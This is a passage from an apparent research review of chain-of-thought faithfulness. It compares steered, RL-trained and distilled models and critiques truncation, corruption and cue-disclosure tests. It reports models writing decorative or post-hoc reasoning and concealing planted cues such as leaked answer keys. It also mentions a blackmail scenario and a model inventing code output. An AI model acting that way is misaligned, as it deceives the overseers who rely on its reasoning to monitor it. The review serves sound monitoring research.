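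Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, tested whether that vector exists before training. They took reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and had a language model mark the sentences where the distilled model backtracked. Then they averaged the activations 8 to 13 tokens before each of those sentences and subtracted the average over the full chains. They did this with activations from the distilled model, and again with activations from the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same text.

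The two vectors were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Adding either vector at layer 10 made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but did not have this effect on the base model. The vector from the base model doesn't point toward "Wait" in the output layer, so it doesn't work by directly raising that word's probability.

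So the base model already represents something that tends to come before backtracking, but only the distilled model responds to it by backtracking. This fits the failure of steering on the same two models, since a vector can only help if the later layers do something useful with it. It also makes "new abilities" seem a little too strong as a description of what imitation teaches, since in this case the distilled model learned a new response to a signal the base model already had.

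What the signal represents is unclear. Ward, Lin and colleagues investigated whether it might be something like uncertainty but could not tell. The direction is also present in a lot of text where no backtracking follows, and is sometimes absent before backtracking, so it can be only part of the mechanism. The base model's vector comes from running it on another model's reasoning chains. A model trained on plenty of human argument might well represent an upcoming correction in such text, yet never write one in its own answers.

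### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Venhoff and colleagues trained their steering vectors to imitate an already trained reasoning model. Vectors can also be trained with reinforcement learning, which doesn't require such a model because it uses the reward directly.

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, added one trainable vector at the end of every layer and froze everything else. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vectors contain about 130,000 trainable numbers, compared with the model's eight billion weights. Training them on GSM8K raised accuracy on held-out questions from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same accuracy as reinforcement learning on all the weights. Across four models and two sets of math problems, the vectors usually came within a few points of full training and sometimes did better.

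But the most dramatic gains in their results are misleading. The base model Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.6% on GSM8K to 73.8% with vectors and 78.9% with full training. A response counted as correct only if it put the answer inside a box command, which a base model is unlikely to do. When Venhoff and colleagues gave the same model a plain prompt and had a language model grade the answers, it scored 51.9%, so most of the 73-point gain probably came from learning the format.

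*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii et al.) compares training steering vectors with full training on six harder math benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.9% with vectors and 43.8% with full training, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 25.8% and 26.4%. Before training, Qwen scored 14.3% and Llama 11.7% when sampling tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, but 24.8% and 21.5% when always choosing the most probable token. Always choosing the most probable token therefore gave about two thirds of Llama's improvement without any training.

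These results do not fit well with the idea that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use each kind of reasoning. In Qwen, the trained vectors gave 97% of the gain from full training, even though each vector is the same at every token and no classifier decides when to apply it. Either much of the timing is also already present in the base model, or a constant vector has different effects in different contexts and so changes the timing indirectly.

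The last layer shows how a constant push can do that. Only the step that turns activations into token probabilities follows this layer, so a vector added there gives each token a fixed bonus or penalty. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bonus multiplies the odds of the word "To" by 20. If "To" has a probability of 5% at the start of a response, the bonus raises it to 51%. If it has a probability of 0.01% in the middle of a calculation, the same bonus raises it only to 0.2%. The bonus applies everywhere but matters mainly at the first token, where several openings are plausible.

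That fits the last-layer vector in Qwen, where putting "To" in the prompt gave most of the same gain. In Llama, Sinii and colleagues found that the last-layer vector mainly promoted "Step", with a weaker effect. When Llama always output the most probable token, putting "Step" in the prompt worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector also affects later tokens when it shouldn't.

This matters for faithfulness because a last-layer vector must improve answers almost entirely through the text it causes the model to write. It doesn't change anything that later tokens can attend to, and at the answer it can only add the same preferences among tokens in every problem, so it can't favor 48 in one and 17 in another. In Qwen, the vector's benefit is about half the gain from full training. Still, the opening word may matter while many of the steps after it do not.

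Steering at earlier layers works better but is harder to interpret. A single vector at layer 14 of Qwen raised the average to 40.0%, which is 87% of the gain from full training. By the final layer, the change it causes in the activations points in quite a different direction from the last-layer vector. A vector at the next-to-last layer promotes "To" as well, but it also favors words about process, such as "calculations" over "solution", which may keep the model from ending its work too soon. A vector in the middle of the network could also change how the model uses the steps it has already written.

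### Turning trained reasoning back on

*Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of steering and training in the same models. The models, two from the Qwen3 family and MiniCPM4.1-8B, have a switch for extended reasoning. Developers sometimes train such models further with the switch off, hoping for better answers without long chains of reasoning. Liu and Honavar suspected that this training mostly brought back the reasoning that the switch had turned off.

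Researchers made a steering vector by subtracting a model's average activations with the switch off from its average activations with the switch on. They then added the vector at every token with the switch off. On 120 competition problems, steering at the best strength produced 92% to 110% of the accuracy gain of the best further-trained version, depending on the model. They also measured how far training had moved each model in the vector's direction and subtracted that amount. This removed an average of 54.5% of the gain across nine trained versions that had improved.

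General damage from the subtraction doesn't explain the loss very well. Two other versions had moved the opposite way in training and become worse, and undoing their movement raised their accuracy. Comparable changes in a random direction had almost no effect. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a different method. In Qwen3-8B, restoring the original values along a small set of activation directions removed most of the gain from reinforcement learning, and putting the trained values into the original model reproduced a considerable part of it.

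A steering vector can reproduce 92% of the improvement from training, but removing the trained models' movement in that direction eliminates only 54.5% of it. The trained models must get the remaining 45.5% in some other way.

A steered chain can also look more like careful reasoning than its results justify. Liu and Honavar counted words and phrases typical of extended reasoning and found that, for each point of accuracy gained, steering produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many of them as training did. At the best strength, the steered models used such phrases nearly as densely as the same models with the switch on, but achieved only about 70% of the accuracy gain.

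All three models had already learned to reason at length, so these results provide little evidence about whether a vector could create such reasoning in a base model.

### From shared mechanisms to faithful chains

If reinforcement learning mostly makes better use of what a base model can already do, steered and trained models may compute the steps in their reasoning chains in much the same way. For example, both would multiply 4 by 12 using the same operation. Tests of whether RL-trained models depend on their chains would then be a reasonable guide to whether steered base models depend on theirs. The argument is weaker for distilled models, because the steering vectors mostly failed to reproduce their reasoning.

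But this is an inference about the steps, and faithfulness also depends on whether the model uses them to reach its answer. Gap recovery measures only accuracy, so a combined model could recover the whole gap and still reach some answers without using the steps it wrote. None of the experiments in this section edited a chain of thought to test whether the answer would change.

Reading the combined model's chain also can't reveal one of the influences on it. When a trained model writes that a result looks wrong, the cause of the remark is inside that model. In the combined model, the cause of the same remark may be the reasoning model's activations, acting through a category and a vector. The base model then writes a reason for checking that may be unrelated to why it checked.

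Venhoff and colleagues print only one full response, and it shows how hard this is to judge by reading. The problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, gets it wrong. When steered with vectors derived from Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, it writes some code and reports that the output is 1. The paper describes no way for the model to run code, so it probably made up the output. It then writes that 1 seems too low, proposes a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, checks these values at three points, and answers 17, which is correct.

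Readers can follow the check, but nothing earlier in the chain leads to the coefficients 8, −8 and 1. They form a polynomial that is standard in this kind of problem, so the model may have recalled it from its training data. If so, the model might still have answered 17 without the code, its supposed output or the remark about underestimation. One way to test this is to cut the chain just before the coefficients appear and ask the model for the answer.

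## How truncation and corruption tests work, and how they mislead

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sets out four tests that interfere with a model's chain of thought and look for a change in its answer. One of them cuts the chain short and asks for the answer. Many later tests of causal reliance are variations on these four, and researchers have since found several ways the results of such tests can mislead.

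Lanham and colleagues mostly tested a 175-billion-parameter chat assistant on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They prompted the model to reason by starting its response with "Let's think step by step". The resulting chains of thought were short, averaging four sentences. After each chain, they asked the model for the single most likely answer.

### Four ways to interfere with a chain

In the early-answering test, Lanham and colleagues asked the model for its answer with none of its chain of thought, then again after adding each sentence of the chain. They counted how often these answers matched the one given after the complete chain. If a model gives the same answer with no chain as with the complete chain, the chain was probably post-hoc reasoning.

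A base model rewrote one sentence of the chain to include a mistake. The assistant then wrote the rest of the chain from that point and answered. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The altered sentence had 20% instead of 24%. The assistant then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Because the answer changed, the assistant was probably not ignoring its chain.

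They also replaced whole chains with strings of dots. A model runs a forward pass for every token, including dots, so if a chain helped only by giving the model more computation, dots should help too. The dots didn't help, but this doesn't rule out hidden computation, because a model that can't make use of dots might still do hidden computation while it writes real sentences.

In the paraphrase test, a model that couldn't see the question reworded the beginning of the chain, and the assistant finished it. If the exact wording contained hidden information that the assistant relied on, accuracy should have fallen, but it stayed almost the same. Lanham and colleagues reworded only the beginning because the end almost always states the answer, which a paraphrase would preserve.

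Paraphrasing a chain of thought may do more harm in models trained to reason. According to *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), paraphrasing shortened most models' chains by about 60% and made their answers less robust. The paper attributes this to paraphrases that reduce expressions of doubt, so the models stop too early. Lower accuracy after paraphrasing therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the original wording carried hidden information.

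Lanham and colleagues intended each test to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, not to prove that a chain of thought is faithful. They couldn't independently observe how the model reached its answers, so they couldn't check whether the tests gave the right results.

### The area over the curve

To summarize an early-answering test, one can plot the share of answers that match the full chain's answer against the position of the cut. The area over the curve is the space between that line and 100%. With evenly spaced cuts, it is roughly the average shortfall:

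area over the curve ≈ average of (1 − agreement)

Suppose the chain is cut at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of its length, and agreement is 40, 50, 70, 90 and 100%. The shortfalls are 60, 50, 30, 10 and 0 points, which average 30, so the area is 0.30. A model with this area often changes its answer as the chain goes on. If agreement is 95, 95, 96, 98 and 100% instead, the shortfalls average 3.2 points and the area is about 0.03, which means the model's answer is nearly always fixed before it writes anything.

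The mistake test also gives a curve, plotted against the mistake's position. On AQuA, which consists of algebra problems, Lanham and colleagues found areas of 0.44 for early answering and 0.52 for mistakes. On ARC Easy, which consists of grade-school science questions, the areas were 0.02 and 0.07. The model got 96% of the ARC Easy questions right with or without a chain, so it hardly needed one. But the area doesn't simply track how much the chain helps. On LogiQA, a logic test, writing a chain raised accuracy by only one point, yet the early-answering area was 0.26, the second highest of the eight tasks. The chains must have changed many answers, with the gains and losses nearly canceling out.

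An average can also hide differences between chains. When Bürger and colleagues tracked early answers on their medical task, the average probability of the diagnosis rose steadily along the chain, but in most individual chains it jumped all at once. An area of 0.30 could therefore mean that every chain settles the answer 30% of the way through, or that 30% of chains settle it at the very end and the other 70% are post-hoc from the start.

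To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used only the cut at zero, checking whether the answer was the same with and without a chain. On multiple-choice questions, a model that tends to choose (A) will often give the same answer both times, whatever its chain contains. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) proposes shuffling the options, asking again without a chain, and normalizing the score by how often the model picks the same letter.

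### Steps that matter without being necessary

Suppose the basketball chain goes 6, 12, 48 and then checks the answer by calculating that eight teams of six people is 48. The model can still get 48 from the earlier steps if a researcher corrupts only the check, or from the check if the researcher corrupts only the earlier steps. Altering one part at a time would therefore make neither part look necessary, even if the model uses both. Early answering has the same weakness, since a model that already has the right answer may still use later steps to confirm it.

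Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, address this with two measurements for each step. The necessity effect is how much the probability of the model's final answer changes when they alter the numbers in that step and leave the earlier steps alone. The sufficiency effect is how much it changes when they make the same alteration after also altering the numbers in all the earlier steps. The True-Thinking Score (TTS) is the average size of the two:

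TTS = ½(|necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect|)

The check in the basketball problem illustrates the calculation, using invented probabilities. When the earlier steps are intact, altering the check lowers the probability of 48 from 0.95 to 0.90, an effect of 0.05. When the earlier steps are corrupted, the probability is 0.70 if the check is intact and 0.10 if it is altered, an effect of 0.60. The score is the average of the two effects, ½(0.05 + 0.60) = 0.325. A test of necessity alone would have given 0.05, making the step look unimportant.

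Zhao and colleagues scored the steps that distilled reasoning models wrote on AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition. The average score was about 0.03 for the distilled Qwen model with seven billion parameters. Only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. They conclude that most steps are decorative, meaning the model writes them without using them. They also used the scores to find a steering direction that makes a model follow or disregard a step.

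The 2.3% figure is easy to misread because the 0.7 threshold excludes steps that are only necessary or only sufficient. A step that is completely necessary but not at all sufficient has effects of 1 and 0, so it scores 0.5, as does a step that is completely sufficient but not at all necessary. To exceed 0.7, a step has to be both necessary and sufficient to a considerable degree.

A bigger problem is that Zhao and colleagues ask for the answer immediately after the step they are scoring. If the chain stops at "each team has six people", the probability of 48 may be low whether the number there is six or seven. Any effect the step has on the answer comes through the 12 and the 48, which the model hasn't written yet. Such a step would score close to zero even though the whole solution depends on it. Later steps did score higher on average, as we would expect if the score mainly detects steps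 close to the result. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some causal pathways. The scores are better evidence about which steps have a large immediate effect than about what share of a chain the model uses.

### Copying a stated answer

Many worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 48." If a researcher corrupts the end of the chain and the model's answer changes, the model may only have copied the altered number. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) tested this with written solutions to GSM8K problems.

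With the ordinary solutions, corrupting the last third of the chain lowered Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy by 76 points, from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third had no effect. When Garcia removed only the answer line and left the rest of the reasoning in place, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by just four points, and the largest loss, about six points, came from corrupting the middle third. The 76-point drop is therefore weak evidence that the important reasoning happens at the end.

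Garcia also varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. These are the same model's accuracies on 300 problems for each combination:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The model did much better when these chains had bad steps and a correct last line than when they had correct steps and a wrong last line. If it had relied on the reasoning when it read them, the opposite should have happened. In the basketball problem, a model like this could read the steps 6, 12, 48, then "The answer is 40", and answer 40.

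The model may still have needed the steps to reach its answer. Garcia had the same model write its own chains and stopped it after each step to ask for the answer. Accuracy was 1.5% before the first step, 2% after it and 27% after the third, compared with 56% for the complete chain. The model seems to have worked toward the answer while writing, although it mostly copied a stated answer when given a finished chain. A corruption test on finished chains measures how a model reads, which may differ from how it reasons while writing.

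Copying was less common in larger models. When the reasoning was correct but the last line was wrong, Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong answer 59% of the time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 30%, and Qwen2.5-32B 1%. A more forceful last line raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B to 100%. But when Garcia put the wrong answer in a header before the question, Qwen2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time.

This problem affects some tests more than others. In Lanham and colleagues' mistake test, the model itself writes the rest of the chain after the error, so a new stated answer results from the error. In early answering, low agreement at the first cuts still shows that the answer wasn't settled in advance. But a sudden rise in agreement at the last sentence could come from a final calculation or just from the sentence that names the answer.

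### Confidence and the "reasoning horizon"

Counting changed answers misses cases where the model becomes less sure but gives the same answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) therefore measured confidence in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the strongest alternative. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and calculated the percentage of the margin that was lost:

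score = 100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If it rises from 4 to 5, the score is −25, which means the model was more confident with the corrupted chain. The full formula also divides both margins by a constant for each model, which cancels out.

Ye and colleagues define the reasoning horizon as the step, not counting the first, where corruption has the largest average effect. They report that it falls 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, and that steps after it contribute little or even do harm. But they tested three instruction-tuned models on three tasks, and the horizon falls within that range in only three of the nine combinations. On GSM8K with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, it comes at step 5 of 8. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles with invented words, it comes at the last of 16 steps for two of the models, which leaves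 no later steps to prune.

The deletion makes the scores hard to interpret. When Ye and colleagues corrupt step 2 of 8, they also remove steps 3 to 8, which the clean chain keeps. A high score might come from the missing steps rather than the error. They acknowledge that a low score is ambiguous too, since the steps before the corrupted one may already have been enough to reach the answer. The deletion also casts doubt on their most striking result. Gemma-2-9B scored −52.5 on PrOntoQA with 99% accuracy. They take this as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, but the model may have become more confident because the chain was shorter.

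Letting the model continue after the error gives the opposite pattern. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered a step, deleted the steps after it, and had the model write the rest. Errors a quarter of the way through led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 27.4% for errors in the middle and 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through. This makes sense because the model builds more of the solution on an early error. When the model has to answer at once, an early step has had no chance to affect anything. A claim that early or late steps matter most is therefore hard to interpret unless the test procedure is also reported.

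### Altering one number in an addition

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what happens inside a model during such a test. It examines GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, as it adds three-digit numbers. The researchers chose this task because the model might be able to do it without written steps, and so might not use the steps it writes.

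Kang and colleagues put 256 different additions into a fixed reasoning format. For 111 + 435, the chain splits 435 into 400, 30 and 5, adds them to 111 in turn to get 511, 541 and 546, and states the sum twice before the response to the user. The researchers then changed one number in the chain and looked at the next result. If 511 + 30 becomes 611 + 30, a model that uses the written number should produce 641, and one that ignores it should produce 541.

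Across the five steps Kang and colleagues studied, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy the final sum from the previous step, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise wrote the original. They conclude that the chain is partly real computation and partly justification of an answer the model reached some other way. When they looked at probabilities rather than just the top token, the model often gave weight to both the original and the altered result in the same case.

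One of their additional experiments suggests a different reading of the 39.3%. The number 511 appears twice in the chain, as the result of the first addition and at the start of the second. The model followed the altered number 21.1% of the time when they changed only the second occurrence, 9.4% of the time when they changed only the first, and every time when they changed both. The results were similar for the response to the user, which always kept the original sum when they changed only the last statement of it and used the altered sum 99.2% of the time when they changed both statements.

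The low rates therefore seem to come largely from contradictions in the text. A person who reads that 111 + 400 is 511 and then sees 611 + 30 would probably take the 611 for a slip. Kang and colleagues think that in most such cases the model works out the right number from the original question, and they count this as justification. This shows that the model has another way to get the number, but not that it uses it when the text is consistent.

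### What the model writes after an error

In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues let the model finish the chain after the alteration. Two people labeled 60 of these continuations, and a language model labeled all 3,072. They found four kinds:

| Kind | What the model does after the altered number | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Points out the error and fixes it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
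| Follow-through | Carries the error through to a wrong sum | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery | Adds a step that cancels the error, without first mentioning it | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override | Carries the error forward, then states the correct sum anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In one case of recovery, the chain added 500 to 252 instead of adding 175, and the model corrected this by subtracting 325. The 60 chains that people labeled came from only five additions, so the larger sample is probably a better guide to the shares, although the language model that labeled it could be making systematic mistakes.

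Lanham and colleagues would count every continuation except follow-through as an unchanged answer, and so as evidence of post-hoc reasoning. These continuations make up 88% of cases by the language model's labels. But a model that writes "wait", redoes the addition and then uses the new result may well be reasoning through its chain. Kang and colleagues therefore group correction with follow-through, while recovery and override look more like attempts to justify an answer the model already had. Kang and colleagues warn that a correction could itself be a rationalization if the model detected the error only because it already had the final sum.

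### How a test changes what it measures

To find out how the altered number affects the next result, Kang and colleagues focused on the second addition, where the model followed the altered number 21.1% of the time. They took the activations that the altered number produces and put them into a run on the unaltered text, one layer at a time. The model mostly gave the result that follows from the altered number when they did this in layers 5 to 19, and mostly gave the original result when they did it in earlier or later layers.

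Inserting a number at late layers had little effect, presumably because later tokens had already drawn information from that position. Early layers seem to flag a number that is wrong from the start as suspicious, so the model avoids using it. A number inserted at layer 8 skips that stage, so the model uses it like any other.

The next experiment tested whether the model avoids the altered number by changing its attention. An attention pattern determines how much each token draws on each earlier one. Kang and colleagues recorded the patterns from 20 other additions without errors and forced the model to use them while it processed chains with an altered number. The model then produced the altered result 73.3% of the time. With patterns recorded from chains with errors, it did so only 14.7% of the time, so the increase wasn't just a side effect of fixing the attention.

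If this is right, the model uses the written number unless it detects an error. A test that inserts an error would then show low reliance because the error itself makes the model stop using the number. Models could plausibly learn to do this because text written by people contains mistakes, and training rewards a model for reaching the correct answer anyway. It therefore helps to have a second way to reach the answer and to switch to it when the first looks unreliable.

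The 73.3% isn't necessarily the true level of reliance either, because fixing the attention is also an intervention. Fixing it at the first addition made the model write seemingly random numbers. At the step that copies the final sum, both kinds of recorded pattern made the model follow the alteration less often. Kang and colleagues chose the second addition for the main experiment because the effect was clearest there, and they studied only one easy task.

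*Thought Branches* (2025) found similar problems in a very different setting, where a model decides whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Replacing a sentence in the model's chain of thought with a handwritten one, or with one from another model or context, had almost no effect on the decision. Having the model generate an alternative itself had much larger effects, and for some types of sentence it eliminated the blackmail or the reporting. The handwritten and borrowed sentences often didn't fit the surrounding text, and the model ignored them or quickly overrode them.

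A test that records only the final answer also misses changes in the rest of the chain, which can be large even when the answer stays the same. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserting irrelevant text or random characters often made chains more than 50% longer, not counting the inserted text.

### Controls for comparing steered and trained chains

A steered chain and a trained chain might get different scores on one of these tests because the questions, the length of the chains or the way the researcher edited them differed. A fair comparison has to hold these constant.

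Question difficulty may matter most in these tests. Jia and Mu made the same kinds of numerical changes to Gemma-2-9B-IT's chains on two sets of problems. On GSM8K, where the model was 86.5% accurate, the changes led to wrong answers 3.9% of the time. On a harder set of arithmetic problems, the figure was 64.5%. If a trained model finds a question easy and a steered base model finds it hard, the steered model could seem to rely on its chain more for that reason alone. Comparisons should therefore use questions that both models answer correctly with a chain and seldom answer correctly without one. Garcia similarly recommends interpreting the effects of corruption only if the model does significantly better with the chain than with the question alone.

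Length is harder to match. In experiments by He and colleagues, steered chains from Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K averaged 83 tokens, while trained chains can run to thousands. A long chain usually states important numbers several times, so altering one copy is less likely to change the answer. The experiment with the two 511s suggests altering every copy of a number consistently. Researchers should also measure both sufficiency and necessity, and remove any statement of the final answer before corrupting or cutting the chain.

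The edits should come from the model that wrote the chain, since a sentence that looks normal in a long trained chain could look foreign in a short steered one. After the edit, the model should be free to continue, and the test should count corrections separately from answers that ignore the error. Otherwise, trained reasoning models, which often check their work, could get a low reliance score for noticing mistakes. But when Jia and Mu had a language model label the continuations that didn't end in a wrong answer, using four different sets of instructions, the share labeled as silently bypassing the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The overall rate of wrong answers didn't depend on the instructions, so it is the safer number to compare.

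Steering adds a choice that has no exact equivalent in a trained model: whether the vector stays on while the model reads the altered chain. A trained model reads with the same weights it used for writing. With a steered model, leaving the vector on throughout adds a third condition to the two chain swaps suggested earlier:

| Vector while writing | Vector while reading the altered chain | What the result reflects |
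|---|---|---|
| On | On | How the steered model uses its own chain, plus any direct effect of the vector |
| On | Off, with the cache discarded | How the unsteered model uses the steered text |
| Off | On | Whether the vector changes how the model reads ordinary text |

Steering the model while it reads an altered chain can change the test's result. Kang and colleagues used Venhoff and colleagues' method to obtain a vector that increases backtracking, then subtracted it at layer 12 while GPT-OSS-20B read the altered number. The model followed the alteration 56.6% of the time, up from 21.1%, although the text was the same. Adding the vector lowered the rate. So if a steering vector that sets off reasoning also makes the model less likely to accept errors, leaving it on during the test would make the chain seem less important than it is.

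Keeping a chain's words the same isn't enough to hold the chain constant, because the model's activations over those words can carry information that isn't in them. Bürger and colleagues took chains that a model had written without a certain fact about the patient, then added the fact to the prompt and measured its direct effect on the answer. For a fact about thyroxine, a thyroid medicine, the direct effect was about 22% of the total effect when the model recomputed its activations over the chain, and smaller when they kept the original activations. For the patient's sex, it was about 8% and hardly depended on the method. A steering vector that is on while the model reads the chain could affect the answer in the same way.

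The fairest comparison would pair a steered model reading its own chain with the vector on with a trained model reading its own chain. It would then pair the steered model with the vector off with the trained model's base model, which would read the trained model's chain. If the vector acts only once, at the end of the prompt, "on" would mean applying it again there before the model reads the altered chain. Adding a random vector of the same size would show how much of any difference comes from disturbing the activations. In the experiment with the backtracking vector, random vectors had no meaningful effect.

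## Test results for prompted, reinforcement-trained and distilled models

No study of differently trained models meets all the conditions for a fair comparison, but a few run one test on several kinds of model. Lewis-Lim and colleagues made the broadest comparison, giving eight models the same multiple-choice questions. Two sizes of Qwen2.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama are instruction-tuned. Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B were trained with reinforcement learning (RL). The other three were distilled from DeepSeek-R1's chains.

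The questions came from five sources. The researchers chose most of these because earlier work had found that chains of thought help little on them. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that combine several facts, MuSR sets problems in short stories such as murder mysteries, and the LSAT is the American law school admission test. The researchers added GPQA for harder questions.

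As in the early-answering test, the researchers asked the model for its answer before the chain of thought and again after each step. Each time, they recorded its confidence, the probability it gave to its final answer. Confidence that stays flat suggests the chain had little effect on the answer.

RL-trained models changed their initial answer in 24% of cases, close to the 25% for instruction-tuned models and far below the 65% for distilled ones. Their changes were more often corrections than those of instruction-tuned models. Confidence was mostly flat in instruction-tuned models, except on GPQA, and often flat in Qwen3-32B. It moved more in QwQ-32B, even when the answer stayed the same. It rose clearly in distilled models, often with a jump at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this late jump as a sign that distilled models needed the entire chain. The jump could also occur because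 the last step states the answer, which is the problem Garcia found with corrupting the ends of worked solutions.

### Models that can't answer at once

Distilled models may change their answers so often because they are bad at answering without a chain of thought. On CommonsenseQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 19% without a chain and 86% with one. The questions have five options, so 19% is close to what guessing would give. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which shares its base model, scored 87% without a chain and 86% with one. If a model's first answer is a random guess among five options, its final answer will differ from it about 80% of the time, whatever the chain contains.

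The distilled model probably did know the answers. It scored 86% on the LSAT's reading questions without a chain, the same as with one, and a model that can do that is unlikely to know nothing about everyday objects. More likely, asking for an immediate answer failed on some tasks because the model had learned only from text in which a long chain comes first. Learning to write long chains doesn't always have this effect, since QwQ-32B scored 84% on CommonsenseQA without one.

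These models still depend on their chains in a sense, but perhaps any chain would work. One could test this by giving the distilled model a chain from an unrelated question before asking for the answer. If its accuracy returned to about 85%, the chain's content would matter much less than the 65% suggests.

A better comparison uses tasks on which the models do about equally well without a chain. Several tasks meet this condition for the four 32-billion-parameter models. The two with the lowest scores without a chain, where a chain has the most room to help, are GPQA and the LSAT's analytical reasoning section, which consists of puzzles about ordering and grouping:

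| Model | GPQA, no chain | GPQA, with chain | LSAT puzzles, no chain | LSAT puzzles, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (prompted) | 36% | 47% | 34% | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B (RL-trained) | 42% | 63% | 32% | 89% |
| QwQ-32B (RL-trained) | 40% | 64% | 40% | 93% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (distilled) | 38% | 61% | 37% | 80% |

On these tasks, the RL-trained models gain at least about as much accuracy from their chains as the distilled model does, and all three gain far more than the prompted model. On the other tasks where the four models have similar accuracy without a chain, such as the LSAT's reading questions, adding one changed each model's accuracy by 8 points or less. When a chain raises accuracy, the share of answers it changed must be at least as large as the gain. QwQ-32B must therefore have changed at least 53% of its answers on the LSAT puzzles, although the average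 for RL-trained models is 24%. That average seems to reflect a choice of tasks on which these models seldom need to reason. The puzzle set has only 230 questions, but its small size can't explain gaps of 50 points.

The same problem affects a much larger survey. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) prompted 16 frontier models to reason step by step, deleted one sentence of the response at a time, and asked for the answer again. Necessity, the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, was 88% for OpenAI's o4-mini both on labeling movie reviews as positive or negative and on GSM8K math problems. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.1% on the reviews and 9% on GSM8K. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that RL-based reasoning training makes models use their steps.

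In a companion test, the researchers gave each model the review and a single sentence of its reasoning. o4-mini reproduced its original label 1.6% of the time. Guessing between the two labels would have reproduced it about half the time, so most of these responses probably contained no usable answer. The same failure would count as a changed answer in the deletion test and inflate its 88% result. One possible cause is a limit on output length, which o4-mini's hidden reasoning could use up before it responds. Because that reasoning is hidden, the researchers could delete sentences only from the model's visible explanation.

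Their grouping of models by training is also doubtful. Two of the three models they call RL-trained are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. They class GPT-OSS-120B as general-purpose, although it is a larger version of the reasoning model that Kang and colleagues studied. They classify Grok-4's reasoning mode as not RL-trained based on its behavior, which is circular if the aim is to explain behavior by training.

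### Reliance doesn't predict disclosure

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also counted how often the chain acknowledged a planted cue when the model switched to the cued answer. One cue was an answer key in the question's metadata. On CommonsenseQA, after a correction for random switching, QwQ-32B acknowledged this cue in 72% of cases, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in 2% and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in 1%. The distilled model therefore acknowledged it about as rarely as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, even though the distilled model's chains changed its answer more often. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the distilled model and QwQ-32B both acknowledged it 42% of the time.

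Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with R1-Distill-14B on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and the distilled model in 54.3%. The researchers then blocked the answer's access to the chain of thought and measured how far the answer probabilities moved. The distilled model's moved more, which suggests that it relied more on its chain. A second measure, based on how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the chain's tokens, suggested that Qwen3-8B relied more on its chain.

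Jia and colleagues trust the second measure because it agrees with disclosure. But if a model can rely on its chain without disclosing what influenced it, agreement with disclosure is a poor test of whether the measure captures reliance. Their first result matches the pattern in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' averages and may have the same flaw, since blocking the chain also forces a distilled model to answer immediately.

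### Examples, instructions and preferences

Before RL on correct answers became common, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how simpler kinds of prompting and training affect a model's reliance on its chain of thought (*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*). They changed the chain while keeping the prompt fixed, then changed the prompt while keeping the chain fixed, and measured how each change affected accuracy. If only the chain affects accuracy, the model is reasoning in the ordinary sense; if only the prompt does, the chain is a post-hoc explanation.

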